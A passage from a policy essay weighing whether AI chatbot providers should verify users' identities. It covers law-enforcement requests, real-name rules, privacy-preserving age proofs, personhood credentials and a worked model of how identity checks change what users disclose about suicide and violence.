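| Account data other than content | 224 | 146 (65%) | 620 |
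| Content | 75 | 62 (83%) | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 (10%) | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, 100 requests to OpenAI for user data produced nothing. Identity verification would have helped with at most those 100, and only if all of them had failed because OpenAI couldn't tell whose account it was. The real number must be lower, because some requests fail for other reasons, such as a legal defect. However, the figures don't include cases in which police had a suspect's name but no account to ask about, or show whether the data led to the right person.

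Requests for account data nearly tripled in the first half of 2026. If that growth continues, users will have more reason to think about who might read their conversations, whether or not they have to verify their identity.

OpenAI sends far more reports about child abuse than about planned violence. In the first half of 2026 it made 126,597 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organisation that reviews such reports and passes them to the police. According to OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting*, the reports may contain information about the user and the victim as well as the illegal material. Several reports can concern one user, so the total is not a count of offenders. The total shows that companies can report crimes on a large scale without verifying most users' identities. Estimating how much passport checks would add requires knowing how many of the reports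 failed to lead police to a suspect.

Protecting young users mostly requires knowing their age. OpenAI estimates it or, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, relies on users who say they are between 13 and 17. OpenAI can alert a parent only if the parent and child have linked their accounts, and checking a user's passport would not show which adult to call.

Courts can struggle to get the conversations at all. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, made this complaint in September while announcing the province's own lawsuit, by which time the user's identity was publicly known.

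Verification could still strengthen some evidence. After a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI identified an account "believed to be associated with the suspect" and told the police. A passport check would make that link firmer, though the defence could still argue that someone else had been using the suspect's computer. Details in the chats can also connect an account to a crime without any document. A local television station found that, three minutes before the shooting began, the user had asked how to take the safety off a shotgun.

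### South Korea's real-name rule

The longest national test of whether names deter bad behaviour online took place in South Korea. In 2007 the country began requiring large websites to verify commenters' identities, usually by checking their national registration numbers. Other readers might see only a nickname, but the site could identify the commenter.

Abusive comments fell by only about one or two percentage points, according to official figures. Some users moved to foreign sites, and Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube instead of verifying names. The records also attracted hackers, who in 2011 stole personal data on about 35 million users of a Korean web portal and its sister social network. In 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the name-verification rule, finding that it restricted free speech without a clear public benefit.

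The Korean figures can't be applied directly to AI, because someone posting an insult wants others to read it, while someone asking an assistant about weapons usually doesn't want others to see the question. But the figures are a reason to doubt that having to give a name deters many people who don't realistically expect to be punished. Deterrence is also likely to be weak for mass shooters. Many are suicidal, and a person who expects to die in the attack has little reason to care that a company knows his name. Deterrence is more plausible for a man with a job and his freedom to lose who is harassing a former partner.

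### Fraudsters and foreign governments

People who use AI for organised deception should be easier to deter than a suicidal gunman, but they are also better at hiding who they are. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covers an OpenAI report announcing bans on romance scammers, influence operations and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. Some of the users had posed as law firms, a dating agency and US officials. People who do this for a living could presumably get a forged document or pay a stranger to pass an identity check for them, and a government agency can issue real documents in false names.

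Requiring a live selfie makes a stolen passport harder to use, but an offender can still pay a passport's owner to pass the check. Verification would therefore raise the price of each account and probably stop the less organised offenders. Others could switch to other services or run models on their own computers, where nobody monitors them. OpenAI's misuse report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, notes that a Chinese influence operator had used more than one AI model.

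OpenAI also finds such groups without knowing who they are. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts, banned in August 2026, that originated in Russia and promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel. Investigators followed AI-generated social media posts to a website with copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia. They linked the accounts by what the operators did, even though the operators tried to hide their origin.

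### Losing the warning

Flagging a user and reporting him to the police both depend on his having written something worth flagging. When a Mother Jones reporter asked ChatGPT how to keep a rifle from jamming, without mentioning any violent purpose, it gave him a detailed list of tips. A would-be attacker could also ask without giving his reasons. If being asked for a passport leads him to leave them out, the company will have his verified name attached to what looks like a sports shooter's question.

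On the Army's official form, soldiers admitted worries about hurting someone far less often than they did anonymously, and patients whose therapists have a duty to warn may hold back too. An AI user with violent thoughts is unusually likely to worry about the police. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, fears that strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them.

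Few other people could replace the lost warning. Attackers often hint at their plans beforehand, which threat assessment specialists call "leakage". A classmate may see such a hint on social media and report it, but usually only the AI company can see what a person tells a chatbot.

Some people keep writing even when others can trace them. The Brazilian farmer allegedly did so for two months. A boy in Finland who stabbed three girls at his school had made hundreds of ChatGPT queries over nearly four months to prepare. Van Rootselaar returned after a ban, when she had good reason to know that OpenAI was watching. Impulsive, deluded or very determined users may write the same things even if asked for a passport, and in their cases a verified name would be useful. But these cases became public because the conversations survived, and incident reports don't include people who said nothing because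 they were afraid of being identified.

The people who hold back are probably more often undecided than determined. A man frightened by his thoughts of hurting his wife can still lose his job or his children if the police come. He also has the most to gain from an assistant that calms him down and urges him to leave the house. An identity check could silence some of the people a conversation was most likely to stop, while doing little about people who have already learned to disguise their questions.

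Business accounts show that knowing who users are is not enough without monitoring. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through their employers, according to Mother Jones. Employers usually know who their staff are, but the contracts largely prevent OpenAI from looking at their conversations. An AI industry source called this "a total blind spot". One threat assessment specialist had seen about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, and most concerned possible violence at work.

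### Studying many accounts without names

Companies can learn some of what they want from monitoring without knowing who users are. OpenAI did not need names to estimate how many users write about suicidal plans. To study violence in the same way, it could replace each account's details with a random code and have software summarise the conversations, leaving out names and places. The software would group similar summaries, and analysts would see only groups above a minimum size, such as 1,000 accounts. They might find that questions about a certain weapon had tripled since a widely reported attack, or that a new version of the model was missing threats that the previous one had caught.

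The minimum group size matters because a summary such as "pupils at a rural school who write about hurting a teacher" might fit only one child, and so identify them. The data would also not be anonymous as long as the company kept the list that connects codes to accounts. But the analysts wouldn't need that list, and the company could restrict it to the few staff who investigate imminent threats.

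Grouping can also expose coordinated misuse if many accounts send nearly identical prompts at the same hours or share a device. The company can ban them together without finding out who runs them. But it can't get an address for the police from a trend, so for an imminent attack it would still have to trace an individual account.

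## Ways to verify a user without attaching a name to the conversation

A company can study large groups of accounts without knowing any names. To keep out children and banned users, it needs to learn something about each user, but that information can be less identifying than a name.

| Design | What the provider learns | What anyone else learns | What the provider gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside company answers yes or no | The user is an adult | The company sees a face or document, and usually which service asked | A name for the police |
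| Check on the user's own phone | Whatever age the phone reports | Nothing | A name, and certainty that the phone is truthful |
| Cryptographic proof of age | The user holds a valid proof | The issuer knows who has proofs | A name, and certainty that the holder is the one typing |
| Personhood credential | The account belongs to one real person | The issuer knows who has credentials | A name for the police |
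| Check after a trigger | The names of users who set it off | The checking company sees their documents | Everyone else's names |
| Exemption for crises | Nothing new | Nothing | The names of people in crisis |
| Sealed Mode | No more than it already knows about the account | Nothing | Routine review and training data |

None of these designs hides what the provider already knows about an account.

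### A yes or no from an outside company

Usually, a site sends the user to an outside company, which examines a face or document and reports the result. OpenAI's age check through Persona works much like this.

The outside company doing the check typically learns which service the person wants to use. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, consider this leak very difficult or impossible to prevent when the check happens at the moment of access. The leak reveals little about someone who uses ChatGPT, as hundreds of millions of people do, but it would reveal more about someone opening a chatbot for people with eating disorders.

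Thieves may also steal the documents. In 2025 a breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord exposed 70,000 people's government IDs and personal data, according to TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity*. The longer a company keeps documents, the more a thief can take. A company that receives 100,000 ID images a week holds about 100,000 at a time if it deletes each one after seven days, but 5.2 million after a year if it keeps them all.

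A phone could read the passport itself and send sites only the result, so no outside company would be needed. This is easy for sites to adopt, but they have to trust that the phone's owner hasn't altered its software.

### A proof that the issuer can't trace

A phone can use cryptography to prove its owner's age to an assistant. The user first proves her age to an issuer, such as her bank, which puts a digitally signed statement on her phone. When an assistant asks her age, her phone sends a proof based on that statement. The assistant checks the signature against a public list of trusted issuers without contacting the bank, so the check doesn't tell the bank which assistant she uses.

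Lueks and colleagues list three conditions for this proof to be private. It must reveal only that she is old enough, the bank must not be able to see where she uses it, and the sites must not be able to recognise her from it.

In the simplest version, a bank gives the user a batch of single-use vouchers, each certifying that the holder of its serial number is over 18. Because she uses each number only once, sites can't recognise her by it. But her link to the conversation is confidential rather than anonymous, because the bank knows which numbers it gave her. If a court ordered both the bank and the assistant's provider to hand over their records, the police could match them.

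A blind signature, which David Chaum devised for digital payments, solves this problem by letting the bank sign a number without seeing it. In this example with small numbers, every result is the remainder after dividing by 33. The bank signs a number by raising it to the seventh power, an exponent it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it, which gives back the original number.

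1. The phone picks a token, 17, and a random mask, 2. It multiplies 17 by 2³ to get 136, which leaves a remainder of 4, and sends the 4 to the bank.
2. The bank checks that the woman is an adult and signs the 4. Since 4⁷ is 16,384, the remainder is 16.
3. The phone divides 16 by the mask and gets 8, which is the bank's signature on 17.
4. The assistant receives 17 and 8. It cubes 8 to get 512, which leaves a remainder of 17, so the signature is valid.

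The bank saw only 4 and 16, and the assistant saw only 17 and 8. Even if they compare records, they can't link the two pairs from the numbers alone, because other tokens, such as 31 with a mask of 4, could have produced the same 4. If the bank signs this way only for adults, the signature proves that some adult obtained the token. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the secret rule.

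Timing can still link a user to her conversation. If she collected a token from the bank at 23:58 and spent it with the assistant at 23:59, the bank and the assistant could guess that she was the same person. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using blind signatures to show websites that a person stands behind each visitor, and has the phone collect its tokens well before it needs them. The bank could also make her token identifiable by signing it with a key it used for nobody else, so her phone should accept only the key that the bank has published for everyone.

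Another solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a user's phone prove that it holds a valid signed statement without showing the statement, so the user can reuse it.

Murdoch and colleagues used paper equivalents of the vouchers and the blind signature in their survey of veterans. The coded envelope resembles the vouchers, because the men had to trust staff to separate it from the questionnaire. The separate postcard resembles the blind signature, because nobody could match it to a questionnaire. However, a man could return the postcard without the questionnaire, or the questionnaire without the postcard, and he could send in several questionnaires without the researchers knowing.

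The researchers printed a code on each questionnaire to learn something about the anonymous men. For example, "504ADBY" meant a man aged 50 or over who had served four years in the Army and received disability benefits, which could describe hundreds of thousands of people. A proof of age is safe for the same reason, but each added detail, such as a postcode, would reduce the number of people it could describe.

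### The EU's age-verification app

The EU is putting such proofs into practice. The European Commission's *The EU approach to age verification* says the Commission published a blueprint in July 2025 and had an app ready for countries to adapt on 15 April 2026. The Commission has asked member states to make age verification available by the end of the year. Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) lists seven pilot countries: Cyprus, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Spain. Users prove their age once to an issuer such as a bank or post office, and sites then receive only a yes or no answer.

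*EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) reports that the European Commission proposed a Kids Act on 17 September 2026 that would extend age checks to AI services. Member states and the European Parliament still have to approve it.

The European Commission says its solution "guarantees full anonymity". Whether it does depends on which kind of proof an app uses. According to Porcelli, the specification's preferred method is zero-knowledge proofs, but it also allows batches of single-use vouchers, and the issuer has seen every voucher. Reuters reports that nobody tells the issuer where a user used a proof. With vouchers, though, this protects the user only as long as the issuer and the site don't compare records.

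The app also had security flaws. Hours after its launch, security specialist Paul Moore showed how he had broken into it in under two minutes, according to heise online's *EU age verification app*. He found that it protected the PIN poorly and that someone could switch off its fingerprint or face check. Such flaws matter most to people who live with someone they fear. The developers have since improved the app's security.

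In July, Moore built a browser extension that gets around the age check itself. It forwards a site's request to an automated phone elsewhere, which returns a genuine proof within seconds. He told TechRadar that anonymous age verification doesn't work and that he expects governments to demand people's identities next.

People can pass on a proof that doesn't identify them. Lueks and colleagues make a similar point about an adult who completes the check for a child, which stronger cryptography would do little to prevent. But checks that identify the user can fail too. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested age checks on European pornography sites and found most methods largely ineffective, including those that combine a document with a selfie. Replacing anonymous proofs with passport checks could therefore make users less candid without keeping out many more children.

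### One person, one account

A personhood credential shows that a user is a real person without showing which one. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, so it could keep a banned adult from coming back, which proof of age can't do. World, which scans people's irises to establish that they are unique, says it has verified about 18 million people.

To recognise a returning user, the assistant needs a code that stays the same for each person. The user's phone can calculate one from a secret number and the assistant's name, then prove that it used a valid credential without revealing the secret. The code would be different for every other service, so Anthropic and OpenAI could not use it to match their users. If OpenAI had required such a credential from everyone, it could have recognised Van Rootselaar's second account, but it would have had no name to give the police.

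Users can get around a ban of this kind in several ways. If a provider accepts credentials from two issuers, a banned user may be able to return once with the second. People can also rent out their credentials, as users of an earlier system called Idena did. The digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by the end of 2026 don't yet support the necessary codes, because a user can delete one and get another, as Porcelli explains.

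An effective ban is also harsher on people who don't deserve it. A novelist who is banned over a murder scene can currently open a new account with another email address. If each person had a single code for life, she couldn't do that, so she would need a good way to appeal. She could appeal under the same code, without giving her name.

Survey researchers use a simpler method, a code that each participant builds from personal facts. *The Airman's Edge Project* (Baker, Bryan and colleagues, 2021) describes a suicide-prevention study that used such codes to follow US Air Force personnel anonymously for 20 months. A woman born in November whose middle name is Jean, whose mother is called Marjorie and who has no older siblings would have the code 11FJM00. In earlier work, such codes had matched up to 92.7 per cent of people's answers over time.

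This method works only for people who want researchers to recognise them, because a banned user could make up different details about their mother. It also doesn't scale. With 12 months, two sexes, 26 letters for each name and up to four older siblings, there are about 81,000 possible codes. That is enough for the study's planned 1,600 participants, but ChatGPT's 800 million users would average about 10,000 people per code. The method is also not fully anonymous, since a colleague who knows a participant's family could work out her code.

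### Checking fewer people

A provider can also keep ordinary identity checks but require them of fewer people. It could ask for a passport only for dangerous capabilities, such as help with finding weaknesses in computer systems. A woman asking about her drinking would then not need to show one. But the provider would not have the names of people who misuse ordinary conversations, including most of those planning violence.

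If flagged conduct triggers the check instead, the provider checks people because of what they have written. This targets violence better, but it could teach users that confiding leads to a passport request. Anthropic's stated reasons could cover both kinds of trigger. A provider could clarify what is safe to mention by publishing the list of capabilities that require a document and promising that users who talk about their own suicidal thoughts, drug use or abuse will never trigger a check by doing so.

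An identity check after the first flag might have given OpenAI Van Rootselaar's name in June 2025, or she might have refused and left. To recognise her when she returned, OpenAI would also have needed to check her second account, which might not have triggered a check.

A service could vary the check according to what the user wants to do. It might require nothing for ordinary conversation, proof of age for adult content, a personhood credential for returning after a ban, and a name only for the most dangerous capabilities.

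Where a check is compulsory, a provider could still exempt conversations about a crisis. Assistants often miss hints, so the provider can't rely on software to recognise a crisis, and the passport request should include a button for people who need help now. Some users would press it to avoid the check. To limit this, the assistant could offer only crisis support in exempt conversations and refuse to write essays or code.

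OpenAI would lose little from this exemption if it still doesn't report self-harm to the police. The difficult cases involve people who are a danger to both themselves and others. A provider would have to decide whether a threat against someone else ends the exemption, and tell users its decision before they start writing.

### Sealed Mode

Christakis (2026), a law professor in Grenoble, proposes limiting what the provider can do with the conversation, whereas the designs so far limit what it knows about the user. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, he compared the policies of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that all five companies reserve the right to have people read users' conversations. He argues that warning users against sharing secrets isn't enough when the product keeps inviting them to share.

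The proposed Sealed Mode would be a separate, clearly labelled part of an assistant, perhaps for health. The provider would delete these conversations quickly and would not train models on them, use them for advertising or pick any at random for staff to read. With the user's permission, it could keep a profile of their conditions, medicines and allergies that only Sealed Mode could use. Existing temporary chats don't carry information about the user from one chat to the next, and their providers rarely promise such strict limits on staff access.

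Christakis wants technology to enforce as much of this as possible, so that users don't depend on promises alone. He points to Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, which run AI on protected hardware designed to keep even the companies from reading users' data.

One objection to Sealed Mode is that people planning crimes would use it too. Christakis would limit it to questions about health and well-being and allow automated checks for dangers such as imminent self-harm. Staff could read a conversation only in exceptional cases, under set criteria and with a record of their access. It is unclear how these rules would treat a man who is afraid he will hurt his wife. Sealed Mode might turn him away as off-topic, leaving him to disclose his fear in the ordinary chat or not at all. If it accepted him, his conversation might be one of the exceptional cases that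 staff could read.

Sealed Mode restricts what follows from a disclosure but leaves it linked to the user's name, so people whose names the provider knows could still use it. The Army study by Vannoy and colleagues suggests that both the link and the consequences affect what people disclose. Soldiers reported fewer suicidal thoughts on a form linked to them than anonymously, and fewer still in the official assessment. A provider could offer anonymous proofs to address something like the first drop and Sealed Mode to address something like the second.

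### Disguising the answer

Randomised response, the method used with the Dutch benefit claimants who rolled dice, protects people even when the researcher knows their names. A provider could use it to estimate how many users have had suicidal thoughts in the past month. Suppose it asks 10,000 people, and each person's phone secretly chooses at random what to send. The phone sends the true answer half the time, yes a quarter of the time, and no a quarter of the time.

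If 500 of them have had such thoughts, about 375 of those will send yes (250 truthfully and 125 by chance). So will about 2,375 of the other 9,500. The provider receives 2,750 yeses, or 27.5 per cent. It subtracts the 25 per cent that chance alone produces and divides by the half who answered truthfully:

(27.5% − 25%) ÷ 0.5 = 5%

That share is correct, but only 375 of the 2,750 people who sent "yes", or about 14 per cent, have had suicidal thoughts. Anyone who obtained the list and took each "yes" as true would be wrong about most of them.

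The disguise widens the estimate's 95 per cent margin of error to about 1.8 percentage points either way, compared with 0.4 if everyone had answered directly and truthfully, so the provider would need about 17 times as many people for the same precision. The protection also weakens if the provider asks every week with fresh random choices. After ten weeks, someone who is suicidal throughout will have sent about seven or eight yeses, compared with two or three from someone who never is.

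More importantly, randomised response is no use in the conversation itself. An assistant can't help a man who has taken cocaine if his phone randomly changes what he says he has taken. The method can show a provider how common a problem is among its users, but it can't find or help the people who have it.

### Whether users would notice the protection

The main objection to all these designs is that a protection changes what people disclose only if they notice and trust it. Christakis cites a study in which 76 per cent of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots. Such people are unlikely to distinguish a blind signature from a batch of vouchers. Searches for Pornhub fell sharply in Louisiana despite its nameless age check, and few people in Coutts and Jann's experiments trusted randomised response.

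Good protections can also look suspicious. Murdoch and colleagues disguised their code as part of a return address on the back of the questionnaire. The code couldn't identify anyone, but a veteran who spotted it might reasonably have doubted the promise of anonymity. A user who holds his passport up to a phone can't see that the phone sends only his age group. News of a hacked app or stolen IDs may add to his doubts, even if his own app uses a different system.

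The timing of the check may encourage candour more than the cryptography does. Someone who proved his age at a post office in March can confirm it to an assistant in November with a tap, without thinking about his passport just before writing about suicide. This helps only people who have already set up the age verification app. PPC Land's *EU spent millions building an age verification app nobody has to use* points out that none of the necessary steps is automatic. A man in crisis who has never installed the app would face whatever other check the provider offers.

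Independent inspection could give people reason to believe the promises. The EU app's code is public, so experts can look for flaws, as Moore did. For Sealed Mode, Christakis considers company declarations, technical standards and official certification. Declarations are quickest but hardest to verify, while certification is the most credible but may not keep up with changes to the product. Most users would still have to rely on the experts' judgment.

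A provider could add another group to the trial described earlier and have its members use an anonymous proof of age that they had set up a month before. Afterwards, researchers would ask all participants who they thought could connect their conversations to their name. If this group gave the same answers as people who had shown the provider a passport, the cryptography would probably have done little to make them more candid.

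Some users might overestimate what an anonymous age check protects. A woman who sees "anonymous" on the check could assume the whole conversation is anonymous, and write about her abortion from an account with her work email address. The notice should make clear that the check hides her name, but that her account and what she writes may still reveal it.

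## A worked calculation of when identification helps and when it hurts

Suppose a provider adopts none of these designs, and simply asks for a passport and records the name. It will probably hear about fewer problems, but may be able to do more about each one. Whether that is a good exchange depends on three numbers:

- *s* is the share of affected users who stay after the check.
- *d* is the disclosure rate after the check, among those who stay, divided by the rate before it.
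- *g* is the chance that a disclosed case turns out well when the provider has a name, divided by the chance when it doesn't.

For disclosed cases, identification brings a gain only if

s × d × g > 1

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users would tell the assistant about a serious problem, and that 20 of those cases would turn out well. After the identity check, 900 users stay (s = 0.9), and 5 per cent of them disclose a problem instead of 10 per cent (d = 0.5), which leaves 45 disclosures. To match the original 20 good outcomes, the provider must raise its success rate from 20 to 44 per cent, so g must be at least 2.2.

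The value of g is limited because no success rate can exceed 100 per cent. If half of the disclosed cases would have turned out well anyway, a name can at most double that share. With the numbers above, s × d × g would then be at most 0.9.

All of this is an illustration and not a measurement. Nobody has measured s, d or g for identity checks on an AI assistant.

### The g that each survey would require

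The table assumes that s is 0.9 and takes d from the surveys that compared more and less private answers.

| Survey result | d | g needed |
|---|---|---|
| US brigade, twofold gap | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| US brigade, fourfold gap | 0.25 | 4.4 |
| British personnel, probable PTSD (1.7% against 4.8%) | 0.35 | 3.1 |
| British personnel, common mental disorders (18.1% against 22.9%) | 0.79 | 1.4 |
| Veterans, if privacy made no difference | 1 | 1.1 |

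The first two rows use the range that Psychiatric News gives for Christopher Warner's survey of soldiers. These rows are probably too pessimistic for a chatbot, because the form with soldiers' names on it was also an official medical form.

Chance alone could have shifted the values in the British rows considerably. The confidence interval for Fear and colleagues' PTSD result corresponds to a required g from about 1.2 to nearly 10. For common mental disorders, where the difference was not statistically significant, the range is roughly 1.0 to 2.0.

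The last row is one reading of Murdoch and colleagues' experiment, which found no clear pattern. Its rates of reported sexual abuse give s × d if they include the men who never replied. Comparing the least private questionnaire with the most private one gives about 1. Comparing the least private questionnaire with the version that had the code on the envelope gives 0.39 (8 against 21 per cent), so the required g is 2.6.

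### Is 0.9 a fair guess for s?

*Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 1,635 adults recruited through online advertisements, supposedly to watch film clips with adult content. Participants first had to prove their age to a verification company that the researchers had invented, using a randomly assigned method. No document or photograph left anyone's device.

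Almost everyone (99 per cent) ticked a box to say they were adults, and 86 per cent accepted an estimate based on their email address. Far fewer completed a face scan (51 per cent) or a government document check (23 per cent). A promise to delete the data raised the last figure to 27 per cent, not a significant improvement. When the document check also tested that a live person was present, 18 per cent completed it. This condition is the closest to Anthropic's check, which may also ask for a live selfie. If s were 0.18, g would have to be 5.6 even if the remaining users were as open as before.

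People have more reason to persist with an assistant they already rely on than with a film study run by strangers. Goldman, in *How Often Do Consumers Balk at Doing Online Age Authentication?*, suggests that refusals depend on how much people need the service, how long they expect to use it, whether there is an easier alternative, and how far they trust whoever runs the check. He also points out that Lin and colleagues' summary doesn't say whether participants expected payment. In a European pilot he describes, only 12 per cent of adults failed to complete the process, which would make s about 0.88. But the adults in the pilot were given the check as a task and didn't have to disclose anything sensitive afterwards.

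In January 2026 Roblox, a games platform whose users already have accounts, began requiring an age check for text and voice chat. By the end of March, 51 per cent of its daily users had completed one, and 65 per cent of those in the US, according to Roblox's *Q1 2026 Earnings Shareholder Letter* (2026). The others could still play, and some may never have wanted to chat, so these figures don't measure how many users stayed. Roblox does say that the checks slowed its growth.

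Disclosures can also fall sharply when s is high. In the example of 1,000 users, the 100 who leave could be the only 100 who had something to disclose. Then s would still be 0.9, but no disclosures would remain. In principle d would account for this by falling to zero, but the British survey's d comes from a group in which only one person in 612 refused to take part, so it can't reflect the effect of people leaving. If people with secrets are more likely to leave, multiplying that d by a general s of 0.9 will overstate the remaining disclosures.

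### When the conversation is the help

Someone who asks which drugs are dangerous to mix benefits from the answer, and the provider can't improve that answer by knowing his name, so g is 1 and any fall in s × d is a loss. With s at 0.9, 29 of every 100 such conversations would disappear if d were 0.79, and 68 would disappear if d were 0.35.

Most disclosures are probably of this kind, and they lower the average g. Suppose a name matters in 5 per cent of cases and doubles the chance of a good outcome there. If all cases start with the same chance, the average g is only 1.05. For the average to reach even the 1.4 in the table, the name would have to make a good outcome nine times as likely in those cases.

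Users lose less than the provider does if the people who leave find help elsewhere. Someone who leaves and has an even chance of finding an equally good assistant is no worse off, on average, than someone who stays but becomes half as likely to mention his problem. The provider loses the warning in either case.

### What the formula leaves out

An identity check also affects people who disclose nothing. A fuller condition would be

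V × (s × d × g − 1) + H + M + R − B > 0

where V is the number of disclosed cases that would turn out well without the check. H is the harm deterred because people know they can be traced, M the harm to minors prevented by keeping them out or giving them a safer version, R the harm prevented by excluding repeat offenders, and B the harm from stolen data. All of them have to be in the same unit, such as good outcomes gained or lost. If V is 1,000 and s × d × g is 0.7, the first term is −300, and the other benefits have to exceed the cost of breaches by more than 300.

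H, M and R should include only what knowing the user's name adds. A provider can protect most minors with an age check, and could recognise a banned user through a personhood credential, so crediting those benefits to a passport check would overstate its value. Evidence from South Korea suggests that H is small for ordinary bad behaviour.

B falls on everyone who verifies, including people who only ask for recipes. If a company holds a million people's documents and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that thieves take them all, the expected number of victims is 10,000 a year. A publicised breach would also make the remaining users more careful, which would lower d.

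### A suicidal adult

For an adult with suicidal thoughts, the best available estimate of d is probably 0.59, from the Army study that compared a linked research form with an anonymous one (3.0 against 5.1 per cent). OpenAI has said that it doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police, so g is about 1 under that policy. With s at 0.9, the product is 0.53, so nearly half of the good outcomes are lost.

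A provider could raise g by sending help. Calls to the US crisis line, 988, give some idea of how often that would matter. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) covers nearly 2 million calls to centres that recorded whether callers were at imminent risk, meaning that the counsellor thought they were likely to seriously harm or kill themselves without intervention. Callers were at imminent risk in 3.4 per cent of calls. Counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's agreement in about a quarter of those cases, and in another 8.4 per cent the responders could not find the person.

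The most favourable assumption for identification is that a name would have saved everyone in those two groups and nothing else would have. On that assumption, and if all the other calls ended well without a name, g is 1.5 for people at imminent risk and 1.01 for callers as a whole, both below the required 1.9. However, the centres recorded dispatches and imminent risk separately, so the two counts may not match exactly. An assistant may also be worse than a trained counsellor at keeping people safe. If it succeeded with only half of the imminent-risk callers who needed no forced rescue, g would be 2 for that group, and the check would do slightly more good than harm there.

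But d would probably not stay at 0.59 if the provider began sending the police. In a 2023 poll that Drapeau cites, 41 per cent of American adults worried that calling 988 would bring law enforcement, and 40 per cent that they would be forced to go to hospital. Among soldiers who expected an official response to their answers, d was about 0.26. If g is 2, the product is then 0.46, lower than when the provider did nothing.

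Of the unknowns, d therefore changes this result the most. With g at 1, the product ranges from 0.23, if users behave like soldiers on the official form, to 0.90, if nobody holds back. *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* offers a hint that d could be low. The study asked people about suicidal thoughts repeatedly in daily life and had safety procedures for those at risk, and 48 of its 81 participants said they had modified what they reported. If all 48 had hidden everything, d would be 0.41, but some may have modified their reports only once.

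Some of the benefit of identification is available without an identity document. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched in May, that lets an adult nominate one person for OpenAI to alert. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the case, which they aim to do within an hour. Any alert is a short message without a transcript. People who turn the feature on may get a higher g, and others can leave it off and talk as before.

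### A teenager

*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997) randomly assigned 562 teenage pupils in California to hear a recorded appointment in which the doctor either promised confidentiality or didn't mention it. With the promise, 46.5 per cent were willing to disclose sensitive information and 67 per cent would go back to that doctor. Without it, the figures were 39 and 53 per cent. Dividing the figures without the promise by those with it gives a d of 0.84 and an s of 0.79. Their product is 0.66, so g would have to be 1.5 to offset the loss.

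The pupils were only imagining the visit, but the value of s is plausible. ACT for Youth's *Who Needs to Know?* cites a national survey in which almost a fifth of 15- to 17-year-olds said they would forgo sexual health care for fear that a parent would find out. Fewer pupils also said they would return when the recorded doctor explained that confidentiality had limits (62 per cent) than when he promised it unconditionally (72 per cent).

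A passport check could have worse results than this, because many 13-year-olds have no passport and others would have to ask a parent for theirs. A teenager who wants to write about being pregnant or about a violent father may not be able to ask.

The result for this user depends most on the value of the conversation itself, which the formula assumes is positive. If chatbots do more harm than good to teenagers who confide in them, losing a third of those conversations is an improvement and M is large. In the Mental Health UK survey, six times as many adult users found chatbots beneficial as said they had received harmful information about suicide. On those figures, fewer conversations would be better only if a harmful one did more than six times as much damage as a helpful one did good. That is easy to believe if some harmful conversations end in death, and the ratio for teenagers may be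 very different.

### A person planning violence

Soldiers admitted worries about losing control or hurting someone 0.4 times as often on the brigade's official form as anonymously. With s at 0.9, g would have to be 2.8 for identification to break even.

Whether g can get that high depends on what the company and the police do. Say that conversation alone calms 20 of every 100 people who disclose violent plans, and that the company reports half of the other 80. Police find half of those 40 in time using ordinary account details, or all 40 using verified names, and they stop everyone they find. Then 40 cases end well without verified names and 60 end well with them, so g is 1.5 and the product is 0.54. If the company reported only 5 per cent of the 80, g would be 1.09. If it reported nobody, as in the Tumbler Ridge case O'Leary described, g would be 1.

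Changing d has a larger effect. If a man would write the same things whether or not he had shown his passport, d is 1 and the product rises from 0.54 to 1.35. Some determined attackers may behave this way, but a man frightened by his own thoughts is much less likely to.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people who write about hurting someone, 10 are planning to do it and 90 are afraid that they might. If d is 1 for the planners and 0.3 for the frightened, the group's average is close to the soldiers' 0.4. An identity check then raises the number of attacks prevented among the planners from 4 to 5.4, even though one of the 10 leaves. It also eliminates about 66 conversations with the frightened. If more than one in 47 of those conversations would have kept somebody from being hurt, the check causes more violence than it prevents. No one knows whether the true rate is one in 10 or one in 1,000,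 so the check could either increase or reduce violence.

*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (CFJC Today, 2026) reports that Van Rootselaar returned after a ban. Excluding people who do this would shift that threshold. If recognising them prevented one more attack among the 10 planners, the check would be worthwhile unless more than one in 27 of the lost conversations would have prevented an attack.
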